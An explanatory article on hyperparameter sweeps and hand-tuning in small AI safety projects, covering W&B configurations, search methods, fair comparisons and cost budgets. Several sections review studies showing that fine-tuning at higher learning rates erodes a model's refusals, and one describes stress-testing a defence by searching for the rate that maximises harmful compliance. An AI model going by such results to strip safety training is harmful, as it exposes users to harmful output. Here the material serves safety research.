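# Hyperparameter sweeps and hand-tuning in small AI safety experiments

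## What a hyperparameter sweep is and what ARENA teaches

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training a machine-learning model and that training does not change. The best-known is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A hyperparameter sweep is a set of training runs, or trials, that a program carries out with different hyperparameter values. The experimenter decides beforehand which hyperparameters to vary and over what range (the search space), how to pick the values, and how many trials to run. The alternative is hand-tuning, in which the experimenter runs one trial, looks at the result, and judges what to try next. Anyone who trains models in a small AI safety project has to use one of these methods or a mixture. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, teaches sweeps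 with Weights & Biases, a commercial tool.

### A small project and its settings

Suppose a researcher has a small language model that refuses most harmful requests. She wants to know whether fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on harmless customer-service conversations makes it refuse less often. She fine-tunes the model, gives it a few hundred harmful requests and counts how often it complies.

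Before she can start, she has to pick a learning rate, a batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) and a number of epochs (passes through the data). Her answer may depend on all three. With a very low learning rate, the model hardly changes and keeps refusing, while with a very high one it may produce gibberish, which doesn't count as compliance either.

A toy calculation shows why training is so sensitive to the learning rate. *How training actually works*, an unofficial study guide to ARENA's material, uses a model with a single weight x and a loss, or measure of error, of x². The slope of the loss is 2x, and each training step subtracts the learning rate times the slope, so each step multiplies x by (1 − 2 × learning rate). If x starts at 5, a learning rate of 0.1 takes it to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56, approaching the minimum at zero. With a learning rate of 0.001, x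 is still above 4 after a hundred steps. With a learning rate of 1.1, x goes to −6, then 7.2, then −8.64, moving farther from zero with each step.

The researcher also needs to split her data into training, validation and test sets. The training set is most of the customer-service conversations. She holds back a few hundred others as the validation set and compares trials by the model's loss on it. The harmful requests are the test set, which she uses only once, to measure the compliance rate she reports, and never to make choices about the experiment. If she wants to compare trials by compliance rate instead, she needs a second batch of harmful requests for that.

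Training also involves random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them. The University of Maryland's *Helpful Tooling for Working with and Debugging Machine Learning Models* lists initial weights, sampling and data shuffling among the sources of randomness, and its sample code seeds PyTorch, NumPy and Python's own generator separately. Trials that differ only in seed show how noisy training is. If the model complies with 12% of harmful requests under one seed and 17% under another, a three-point gap between two learning rates is weak evidence that the learning rate made a difference.

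Now she has to find decent settings. Tuning by hand, she might start with a learning rate of 0.0001, see the validation loss fluctuate, drop to 0.00003, find that too slow, and settle on 0.00005 after five or six trials. She bases each choice on everything she has noticed so far, including things she wasn't looking for. With a sweep, she would instead use her judgement before seeing any results, to choose a range of learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and three batch sizes. She would then start twenty trials and read the results the next morning.

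Which hyperparameters belong in that search space depends on the experiment. Researchers distinguish the scientific hyperparameter, whose effect they want to measure, from nuisance hyperparameters, which they must tune separately for each condition, and fixed hyperparameters, which they hold constant.

### Grid, random, quasi-random and Bayesian search

The obvious method is grid search, in which the experimenter lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the program tries every combination. Three learning rates and three batch sizes make nine trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters, so six hyperparameters with three values each need 3⁶ = 729 trials.

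Random search draws each trial's values at random from the allowed ranges, and it often works better than a grid. Suppose that in the researcher's project the learning rate matters a great deal and the batch size hardly at all. Her nine-trial grid tests only three learning rates, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, each with three batch sizes, so six of the trials add almost nothing. Nine random trials test nine different learning rates. If the learning rates that work well fill a fifth of the range, the chance that at least one of the nine random draws lands among them is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%.

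The argument goes back to Bergstra and Bengio's *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012). *Multi-Task Learning for Argumentation Mining* (2019) reproduces their drawing of the nine-trial case. Bergstra and Bengio also ran random search over the ranges used in a large earlier study, which had configured neural networks by grid search and by hand. Compared with the pure grid, random search found networks as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. They also found that different hyperparameters matter on different datasets, which makes it hard to build a grid around the important ones in advance.

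Random search's advantage over grid search grows with the number of hyperparameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with six hyperparameters and a budget of 60 trials. A grid can cover only about two values of each hyperparameter, since 60 to the power of one sixth is just under 2, while random search tries 60 values of each. This advantage depends on only a few of the hyperparameters mattering much, which is often true in practice according to *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a survey of the field. A smaller advantage is that the experimenter can add more trials to a random search at any time, whereas refining a grid partway through is awkward.

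Random draws sometimes bunch together and leave part of the range empty. Quasi-random search uses number sequences that spread the trials evenly, while still giving each hyperparameter many distinct values. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues, 2017) tested it on language models and image classifiers and reached suitable values in far fewer trials than random search needed. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) cites this result with approval, but the 2021 survey concludes that evenly spread sampling does not seem to beat plain random sampling significantly. The Bousquet experiments are closer to what a safety researcher does, since they tuned deep networks, and the method needs no extra trials. It is unlikely to make up for a badly chosen range, though.

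In Bayesian search, the program updates a statistical model of how the score depends on the hyperparameters after each trial, then uses that model to pick promising values for the next one. This resembles hand-tuning, except that the program makes the judgements instead of a person. The Weights & Biases documentation recommends Bayesian search for small numbers of continuous hyperparameters and warns that it scales poorly beyond that.

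### Why learning rates go on a log scale

Random search also needs a rule for drawing values from a range. The natural choice, an even draw, works badly for learning rates because the ratio between two rates matters more than the difference. Raising the rate by 0.001 doubles the size of every training step if the rate starts at 0.001, but adds only 1% if it starts at 0.1. An even draw between 0.00001 and 0.001 puts 91% of trials above 0.0001, so only about two of the researcher's twenty trials would test rates below that.

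The researcher can fix this by sampling the logarithm of the value uniformly, so that each tenfold range gets the same share of trials. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) describes this as the typical way to sample a hyperparameter. The researcher would then run about ten trials on each side of 0.0001.

### A sweep in Weights & Biases

Weights & Biases, or W&B, records training runs and displays them on a web dashboard, and it can also run sweeps. The user first writes a configuration. One for the project above might look like this:

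```yaml
program: finetune.py
method: random
metric:
  name: validation_loss
  goal: minimize
parameters:
  learning_rate:
    distribution: log_uniform_values
    min: !!float 1e-5
    max: !!float 1e-3
  batch_size:
    values: [8, 16, 32]
  epochs:
    value: 2
  seed:
    value: 1
run_cap: 20
early_terminate:
  type: hyperband
  min_iter: 3
```

The `program` line names the researcher's training script. The `method` can be `grid`, `random` or `bayes`; there is no quasi-random option. The `metric` is the number that the script reports and the sweep is meant to improve. Bayesian search and early stopping use it, but random search on its own doesn't. The `parameters` section defines the search space, and a hyperparameter given a single `value` there stays the same in every trial.

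Some of these lines guard against mistakes that are easy to make. According to Weights & Biases' *Sweep configuration options*, a random or Bayesian sweep runs until someone stops it, so `run_cap` limits this one to 20 runs. If the user gives a decimal minimum and maximum but no distribution, W&B draws evenly between them, which is the bad rule for learning rates. Some of W&B's example configurations do this, drawing the learning rate evenly between 0 and 0.1, so nine trials in ten land above 0.01. The similarly named `log_uniform` treats the minimum and maximum as exponents, so the limits above would produce learning rates slightly greater than 1. The `!!float` is there because YAML files need it before a number in scientific notation.

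Next the researcher registers the sweep by typing `wandb sweep` and the name of the file, which returns an identifier. Weights & Biases' *Initialize a sweep* describes how the work is then split between a controller and agents. The controller, normally on the company's server, sends out hyperparameter values. The agents, which are programs on the researcher's own machines, do the training. She starts an agent with `wandb agent` and the identifier. The agent gets a set of values from the controller, runs the training script with them, reports the results and repeats this until the sweep is finished or the agent reaches a limit she set with `--count`.

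With two GPUs she can start two agents and finish the trials in roughly half the time. On a shared cluster she can submit the agents through the job queue. Kempner Institute's *Weights & Biases*, a walk-through for users of a Harvard cluster, submits twelve jobs of one trial each and lets two run at a time.

The `early_terminate` lines turn on Hyperband, a rule that saves GPU time by stopping unpromising trials early. At certain checkpoints, the sweep compares a trial's metric with the values from earlier trials and stops the trial if it is doing badly. With `min_iter: 3` and the default spacing, the checkpoints fall at the 3rd, 9th, 27th and 81st time the script logs the metric, so Hyperband saves no time if the script logs validation loss only once, at the end. W&B also applies the rule only once every few minutes, so a very short fine-tuning run may finish before W&B checks it. Hyperband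 may also stop a good trial, because a trial with a low learning rate improves slowly at first and may catch up later.

W&B draws three plots by default, according to Weights & Biases' *Visualize sweep results*. One is a scatter plot that compares the trials. Another is a parallel coordinates plot, which has a vertical axis for each hyperparameter and one for the metric. Weights & Biases' *How do I use the parallel coordinates chart in W&B?* explains that each line across the axes is one trial. If the lines that end at a low validation loss all pass through the same part of the learning-rate axis, that range of learning rates is worth examining more closely.

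The third plot ranks the hyperparameters by how well they predict the metric. Weights & Biases' *Parameter importance* describes two figures for each hyperparameter, its linear correlation with the metric and an importance score. W&B gets the score by training a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict the metric from the settings. A learning rate that works best in the middle of its range can have a correlation near zero and still be the setting that matters most. The importance score can capture this kind of nonlinear relationship, but twenty trials are not many to train a forest on. Weights & Biases also cautions that outliers can distort the correlations when trials are few.

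None of this requires W&B. Trackio, Hugging Face's free experiment tracker, deliberately has no sweep feature. Hugging Face's *Hyperparameter Sweeps* describes a sweep as an ordinary Python loop that draws values, trains the model and records the result. Its random-search recipe samples the learning rate on a log scale in one line, by raising 10 to a random power between −5 and −1. For Bayesian search, it uses Optuna, a separate library, to choose the values. The page also suggests having a coding agent do the whole job from a short request that gives the ranges and the number of trials.

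### Where sweeps sit in ARENA

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a bootcamp of four to five weeks for about 30 people at a time. It runs at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a workplace shared by safety organisations and researchers. Its stated mission is to give participants the engineering skills, community and confidence to contribute to technical AI safety. Applicants should code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA reports that of the 26 people who finished the May and June 2026 edition, 12 held or were pursuing doctorates and 8 arrived with experience in AI safety.

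The announcement for ARENA's January 2026 edition lists "Hyperparameter search with Weights and Biases" in an opening week on neural network fundamentals, alongside PyTorch basics, optimisation and backpropagation. ARENA kept the topic for the May edition and the one that began in October. The week is optional for people who already know the material, but ARENA recommends it to everyone. In May, 25 people attended it and two skipped it. Participants rated their grasp of neural network fundamentals at 5.7 out of 10 before the programme and 8.0 after it, but that rating covers far more than sweeps. Later weeks cover interpretability, reinforcement learning and model evaluation, and the programme ends with a one-week research project.

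Sweeps appear to be a small part of the fundamentals material. The unofficial study guide treats writing optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights) as the core of the relevant unit. It lists W&B logging and sweeps under optional "stretch" work, in which learners fine-tune a ResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. *ARENA learning experience* describes how one person worked through the material alone. They spent two hours on the optimisation unit and listed using W&B among the things they learnt there, but did not mention sweeps.

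Sweeps are easier to learn on an image classifier because the score that the sweep improves, accuracy on held-out pictures, is also the score that people want to report. In the fine-tuning project, the sweep lowers the loss on customer-service conversations, but the researcher reports compliance with harmful requests. Two trials with the same validation loss could differ widely in compliance, and she couldn't use the sweep to decide which result to trust.

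## The case for sweeping systematically

The main argument for sweeps is that they make comparisons fair. If one condition of an experiment runs at a good learning rate and the other at a bad one, the difference between their results is partly due to the learning rate. An experimenter who has tried only one rate per condition can't tell how large that part is.

Suppose the researcher with the customer-service data goes on to test a defence. She mixes some refusals of harmful requests into the training data and fine-tunes a second copy of the model on the mixture. The second copy complies with 6% of her harmful requests, compared with 14% for the copy trained without refusals. She trained both copies at a learning rate of 0.0001, but this comparison is fair only if that rate suits both datasets about equally well. If it is too high for the plain conversations and about right for the mixture,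 part of the eight-point gap would disappear if she trained each copy at a suitable rate. The true gap could also be larger than eight points.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to compare fine-tuning methods at a shared learning rate. The paper covers LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices instead of the model's own weights, and nine variants that other researchers had proposed as improvements. One variant, PiSSA, differs from plain LoRA in the starting values of the added matrices. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, fine-tuned on maths problems. Each figure is the average accuracy of three runs.

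| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000063 | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| Each at its own best rate | 20.5% | 20.7% |

At a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA leads by three points, and at 0.0011, plain LoRA leads by more than four. With each method at its own best rate, the gap is 0.2 points, well within the noise between training runs (standard deviation about 0.8).

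The one-weight toy model helps explain why the best rates differ. If the loss is c × x² instead of x², each training step multiplies x by (1 − 2c × learning rate). Only the product of c and the learning rate matters, so a loss that curves ten times as sharply needs a rate ten times lower to make the same progress. Lee and colleagues measured this curvature at the start of training on another small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The curvature was about ten times higher for PiSSA than for plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower.

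### The playbook's method

*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), which Google now publishes as a series of guides, sets out a procedure for keeping such comparisons fair. One of these guides, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, starts by classifying each hyperparameter as scientific, nuisance or fixed. If a hyperparameter is fixed, the conclusion may not hold at its other values.

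Whether a hyperparameter is scientific or a nuisance depends on the question being studied. In Google's example, the question is whether more layers improve a network, so the number of layers is scientific. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because its best value usually changes with the network's design. In the researcher's new experiment, the scientific hyperparameter is whether the training data includes refusals, and the learning rate is again a nuisance.

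If she had unlimited computing power, Google would advise her to treat batch size and the number of epochs as nuisance hyperparameters too. On a limited budget, each extra nuisance hyperparameter spreads the trials more thinly, and she might tune one condition worse than the other. Google therefore advises fixing a hyperparameter when the resulting caveat is less of a burden than tuning it, unless it interacts strongly with the scientific hyperparameter. It advises against fixing the learning rate in most cases.

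Lee and colleagues' results support fixing the batch size. When they held PiSSA's learning rate at 0.00002 and tuned only the batch size, accuracy on Gemma-3-1B peaked at 16.1%. When they tuned the learning rate instead, accuracy reached about 20.6% at each of three batch sizes. So the researcher might fix the batch size at 16 and the epochs at 2, and say so in her write-up.

She then runs a separate sweep, which Google calls a study, for each condition. Both sweeps have the same search space and number of trials, and she compares the best trial from each. In Weights & Biases, this takes two configuration files that differ only in the dataset.

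She should check where the best trials fall in the search range before she believes the comparison. If the best learning rate is close to the edge, a better one may lie outside the range, and Google advises widening it and running more trials. A plot of validation loss against learning rate, with one point per trial, makes this problem easy to see. Google also recommends looking at the loss curves of at least the best few trials, since the final number can hide overfitting or a run that was still improving when it stopped.

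Isolation plots help when the scientific hyperparameter has many values. Suppose the researcher varies the share of refusals in the data from 0 to 10%. She puts the share on the horizontal axis and, for each share, plots only the best trial across all learning rates. If she drew the shares at random, she can divide the axis into slices and plot the best trial from each. Google's example plots an image classifier's error against the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. To decide whether to use weight decay, the experimenter compares the best point on the plot with a baseline that has no weight decay and an equally well-tuned learning rate.

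A small project can do a basic version of all this with very few trials. Advice for alignment researchers lists failing to sweep the learning rate as a mistake to avoid in fine-tuning, and suggests trying values around the optimizer's usual one. For Adam, a common optimizer, that is often about 0.0001, so a first sweep might try 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The training loss and validation accuracy then show which values to explore next. Closer spacing is worthwhile only if the project needs the best performance, not just a reasonable learning rate.

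With two conditions, this comes to eight trials. The range won't always be wide enough. LoRA's best rate in the table, 0.00063, is above the range, while PiSSA's is within it. An experimenter who compared the two methods at these four values would probably find that LoRA did best at 0.0003, the highest of them, and would know to try 0.001 as well.

### Measuring an effect instead of improving a model

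The playbook's stated aim is to make the deployed model as useful as possible. A safety researcher usually wants to measure an effect and may never deploy the model. She still needs to tune all conditions equally and search a wide enough range, but "the best trial" is harder to define.

If she picked the trial with the lowest compliance in each condition, she could end up with a learning rate so low that the model had learnt almost nothing. Her original rule, picking by validation loss, avoids this. It is also how a company might pick if it were fine-tuning a model for its own purposes without thinking about refusals, which is the situation she wants to study.

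The learning rate may also be worth treating as a scientific hyperparameter. Google says it rarely is one, because the best rate for one training setup may not be the best for the next. But the companies that fine-tune models will use many different rates, so if compliance with harmful requests rises steeply with the learning rate, that is a finding in itself. The researcher has already trained a model at each rate, so with some extra evaluation she can report compliance across the whole sweep as well as for the trial she selected. She should settle the selection rule beforehand, so that the extra results don't influence her choice.

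### Leads that shrink after tuning

Research on LoRA suggests that fair tuning often changes the outcome of a comparison. Lee and colleagues looked at 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank (the size of the added matrices) together. Some of the claimed gains were large, such as PiSSA's gain of about 10% on a set of school maths problems.

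Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and all nine variants on Qwen3-0.6B over a thousandfold range of learning rates. The best accuracies of the ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. On three larger models, they compared LoRA with four of the variants, and the gaps in the main comparisons ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Plain LoRA's average score was 55.23 at the lowest learning rate and 79.66 at 0.0001. A variant that does well at low rates would look far better than LoRA at the lowest rate but ordinary at 0.0001. Only RaSA clearly beat LoRA's peak, with 81.37. Lee and colleagues also mention LoRA-One, which they did not test. Its developers swept the learning rate thoroughly and still reported a lead of about 2%. So tuning removes most of these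 gains, but a few small ones seem to be real.

Optimizers for pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, have a similar history. Several papers claimed that a new optimizer trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, by changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change lowered the loss noticeably. None of the new optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

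Much of the advantage originally reported for the new optimizers came from a weak baseline. Several of the earlier papers used AdamW settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and trained a small model up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those reported for the new optimizers. SOAP's developers were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately, and the speedup they reported was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

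Bad settings can also hide a real advantage. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for model size using rules they had derived. Three of the newer optimizers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew.

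That conflicts with Wen and colleagues' finding that the advantage shrinks with size, perhaps because the two teams chose settings for large models differently. Few small safety projects pretrain models that large, but they do propose new methods, and tuning only the new method or only the baseline will bias the comparison toward whichever was tuned.

### Learning rates and lost refusals

Some of the best evidence from safety research concerns the researcher's original question, whether fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model comply with more harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run these experiments once, at fixed settings, because of the cost, and generally haven't tested different learning rates.

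One early exception is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which gives results for two learning rates and four batch sizes. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of the model's responses to harmful requests were highly harmful. After one epoch, the share was 16% to 24% at a learning rate of 0.00002 and 31% to 46% at 0.00005, depending on the batch size. Harmfulness rose at all eight settings, so tuning would not have reversed the conclusion, but the effect was roughly twice as large at the higher learning rate.

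In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor settings cause much of the damage. They fine-tuned the same model on Dolly, another harmless dataset, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, epochs and gradient accumulation (the number of batches that contribute to each weight update) lowered the rate from 15.96% with ordinary settings to 4.62%. The model's score on a test of general usefulness rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

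A lower learning rate might protect refusals simply because the model learns less. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by training the slower configurations for more epochs. In one such comparison, the attack success rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56% while usefulness stayed about the same or improved.

Their results also include a defence much like the researcher's, in which the model trains on safety examples alongside the new data. On Dolly, this defence brought the attack success rate down to 4.81%, which is 11 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning but no better than the tuned model, which saw no safety examples. The defence might also gain from tuning, so this doesn't show that safety examples are useless. A-GEM, another method that uses safety data, reached 0.58% but made the model less useful. Kim and colleagues' own method, which keeps a running average of the model's weights during training,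 reached 2.70%, about 13 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning and about 2 points lower than the tuned model.

Tuning did not help everywhere. On prompts that try to elicit toxic text, the tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned one, with an attack success rate of 6.37% against 5.66%. On jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), tuning only reduced the rate from 57.5% to 48.85%. The tuned model did worse on harmless prompts too, scoring 74.76 against 80.48. When Kim and colleagues used a third dataset, ORCA, fine-tuning without special tuning left the attack success rate at 0.19% or less, so tuning could barely lower it.

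More recent work suggests that some earlier studies made the opposite mistake and underestimated the damage. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, coding and translation. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 substantially increased the damage to safety in all three models and on most of the tasks.

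At the higher rate, the attack success rate averaged 20.24% for Llama, 19.06% for Qwen and 78.75% for Mistral across three sets of harmful prompts. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rates were 12.75%, 9.5% and 65.5% on one of those sets, so the increases are only a rough measure of the damage. The higher rate also gave better accuracy on most tasks, so a user who tunes only for accuracy would tend to choose the more harmful setting.

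An earlier study concluded that ordinary users who fine-tune a model for a specific task are unlikely to make it harmful by accident. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such studies may have underestimated the risk because they used conservative learning rates and models with stronger safety training. Their own experiment tested only two learning rates, a very small sweep, and can't fully separate these two explanations. Mistral, the model with the weakest safety training, lost a great deal of safety even at the lower rate.

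Kim and colleagues think that researchers have overestimated the harm from fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues think that some have underestimated it, but their measurements are compatible because both found more damage at higher learning rates. A ten-point rise in attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmless data is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate.

Default settings that are nearly ideal for a task may still give an unrepresentative safety result. According to Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study*, a guide to the company's fine-tuning service, the service's default settings usually come within 0.5% of the best result, so someone who only wants a model that performs well may gain little from a sweep. But Kim and colleagues found settings with similar usefulness and very different attack success rates.

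### Findings that something does not happen

Suppose the researcher fine-tunes her model at one ordinary learning rate and compliance jumps from 2% to 14%. If the jump holds up across several seeds, she has shown that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. She doesn't need other learning rates for that claim, although she would need them to say how large the effect usually is. If compliance stays at 2%, she has only shown that it didn't rise at that learning rate. To claim that fine-tuning on this data is safe, she has to test the rates that other people might plausibly use.

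The number of trials she needs depends on how narrow the harmful range might be. If compliance rises only in the top fifth of the range from 0.00001 to 0.001 on a log scale, which means above about 0.0004, the four-value sweep would miss the effect because it stops at 0.0003. Rates drawn at random from the full range would each have a one-in-five chance of landing in the harmful part, so she would need 14 of them to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. With evenly spaced rates, she would need only six, each about 2.5 times the one before, to be certain that at least one falls in any harmful band of that width.

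She also needs evidence that the training worked. If the validation loss on customer-service conversations hardly moved, she can't use unchanged refusals to judge the effect of learning the task. The same problem arises with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. If the probe fails to detect whether the model is lying, the activations may lack that information, or the probe's learning rate may have been too low.

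Claims that a defence works need the widest sweeps, because they are claims that an attack will fail. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals can choose the learning rate and will keep whichever one works. A researcher testing the defence should therefore look for the rate that produces the most compliance, excluding any so high that the model outputs gibberish. If she finds no increase, she can report the range she covered, for instance by stating that compliance did not rise at any of six learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001, with a batch size of 16 and two epochs.

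## The case for defaults and adjustment by hand

A sweep is useful once the researcher knows what she wants to measure and trusts the code that measures it. Early in a small project, often neither is true. If she starts from default settings and adjusts them by hand, she finds out sooner what is wrong.

Common advice in empirical alignment research is to start with the version of an idea that takes the least effort and computing. The researcher first sends a model ten to a hundred messages in a chat window, then adds worked examples to the prompt, then samples many answers and keeps the best. Fine-tuning comes next, and reinforcement learning comes last because it takes the most computing and the most complicated code. The researcher with the customer-service data could paste a few of the conversations into a prompt, add a harmful request and read the reply. An hour of this wouldn't tell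 her what fine-tuning does, but she might notice that the model answers some harmful requests by offering to transfer the call, and that her scoring script counts this as compliance, an error that changing the learning rate wouldn't fix.

When she does fine-tune, the same advice is to start with a fine-tuning service's default settings. She can also cut the evaluation to 1,000 examples, or even 300, which shortens each round but makes the score noisier. The aim is to start a run in the evening, read the results in the morning and set up the next experiment that afternoon. Runs longer than about 16 hours don't fit this schedule, and neither does a sweep that occupies her only GPU for three days.

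### Bugs that a sweep hides

A disappointing first result may come from a bug rather than poorly chosen hyperparameters. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy points out that mistakes in training code often produce no error message, and the network usually still trains, only a bit worse. In his examples, a programmer flips images left to right but forgets to flip the labels, or clips the loss instead of the gradients (the slopes that determine each weight update), which makes the network ignore unusual examples.

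Suppose the researcher's formatting code leaves out the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Her fine-tuned copy learns a slightly garbled format, and its refusals weaken for a reason unrelated to customer service. Every trial in a sweep would share this bug. If compliance rose at all twenty learning rates, she would be more confident in a false result than if she had tried only one. The sweep could also lead her to choose a learning rate so low that the bug does little damage, and she would then miss the symptom that might have helped her find it.

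Karpathy puts tuning fifth in a list of six steps, after a series of checks that need only a run or two each. Before training, a classifier with n classes should have a loss of about −log(1/n), the value for pure guessing. For a probe that separates a model's lies from its true statements, that is 0.69. The experimenter then trains on as few as two examples and confirms that the loss falls to its minimum. Another check is to train a copy with every input set to zero, which should do worse than one trained on the real data. If a probe can't fit two examples, the experimenter will find the problem faster with these checks than with a sweep over validation accuracy.

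Long runs make this kind of debugging harder. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes the trap of testing one idea a night and having nothing to show after a week. Running several trials at once helps only partly, because it costs more and can keep the experimenter from working out what evidence would settle the question. Productivity improved with fewer experiments and much more thought before each one.

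Once the code works, though, automatic tuning can find better settings than hand-tuning. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, 2023) compared automatic tuning tools with hand-tuned settings on a range of algorithms and environments, and the tools often got better performance with less computing. The bugs are a reason to sweep later. Google's tuning guide is likewise written for people who already have a working pipeline and a reasonable result.

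### What one run can teach

A sweep reduces each trial to a number, which leaves out much of what the researcher needs to know. Karpathy likes to watch a network's predictions on a few fixed examples as it trains, because the amount of jitter shows when the learning rate is far too high or too low. In a safety experiment, the researcher can read the model's replies. A compliance rate of 14% could come from a model that has become more willing to help with everything, or from one that complies only when a harmful request sounds like a customer's question. These are different findings, and the researcher might want to follow each with a different experiment.

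Sweeps also require human judgement. Google says that no algorithm can yet search the whole space of configurations efficiently without human guidance. Most search tools work inside a space that a person designed, and the design can matter a good deal. Google recommends running an automated search in each round, then having a person use the results to redesign the space for the next. It also recommends spending most of the effort on understanding the problem and comparatively little on lowering the validation error. This advice supports looking closely at results between sweeps, but it gives little reason to give up sweeps.

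### A worked budget

Suppose each fine-tuning run takes 20 minutes on one GPU. The researcher has two conditions, with and without refusals in the training data, and tries four learning rates for each. She then repeats the chosen rate in each condition with two more seeds. That makes 12 runs, or 4 GPU-hours.

The number of runs grows much faster with a full grid. Four learning rates, three batch sizes and three numbers of epochs make 36 combinations. Running each under two conditions with three seeds takes 216 runs, or 72 GPU-hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) prices an hour on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, at $2.50. At that rate, the small plan costs $10 and the grid costs $180.

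They also value an expert's time at $119 an hour, so the whole grid costs about as much as ninety minutes of expert work. For runs this short, money is a weak reason not to sweep. The wait is a better reason, because the grid takes three days on one GPU, and if she then finds a bug in her formatting code, she has to start again. Ten rounds of the grid would take a month and cost $1,800, while ten rounds of the small plan would take 40 hours and cost $100. Money matters more when runs are longer. At five hours per run, the grid costs $2,700 and the small plan $150.

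The small plan is also a sweep, because she fixes its learning rates in advance. The cost objection therefore applies to large grids but not to the basic learning-rate comparison.

### What random trials can promise

The number of trials in a random search can be chosen by the chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of the search space. Each trial has a 95% chance of missing that region, so the chance that at least one of n trials lands there is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the researcher's two conditions, and its costs include two extra seeds per condition at the end.

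| Random trials per condition | Chance of a top-5% setting in one condition | Chance in both | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 11% | 6.7 | $17 |
| 20 | 64% | 41% | 14.7 | $37 |
| 60 | 95% | 91% | 41.3 | $103 |

The formula holds for any number of hyperparameters, but "the best 5%" refers to a share of the settings in the search space, and those settings may score far below the best possible result. If the researcher chose a poor range, even the best 5% of it will be poor. She also has to recognise the good trial afterwards, and noisy scores can make that difficult.

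For a single hyperparameter, a target of 5% of the range is stricter than she needs. On a log scale from 0.00001 to 0.001, the top of a band that wide is only 1.26 times its bottom. In Lee and colleagues' results, LoRA lost just 0.7 points of accuracy when the learning rate rose by a factor of about 1.75, from 0.00063 to 0.0011. A few evenly spaced rates are usually enough. Sixty random trials make more sense when several hyperparameters matter and she doesn't know where to start.

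### Starting from other people's sweeps

A researcher often has some idea of a good starting value, because other people have published their sweep results. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports learning-rate sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. If a paper reports good results from full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00002, a sensible first LoRA trial uses 0.0002. For runs shorter than about 100 steps, preliminary evidence favours a factor of about 15.

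From the same sweeps, the company fitted a rule for models of different sizes. The best rate is proportional to

M × (2000 / hidden size)^p

where the hidden size is the length of the vector that carries information from layer to layer, M is 9.8 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning, and p is a constant that differs between Llama and Qwen. If p were 1, for example, a model with twice the hidden size would need half the learning rate.

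A rule like this lets the researcher sweep on a small model and transfer the result to a larger one in the same family. If the small model has an eighth as many weights, each trial takes roughly an eighth of the compute. Qiu and colleagues' optimizer comparisons showed that she shouldn't copy the learning rate across unchanged.

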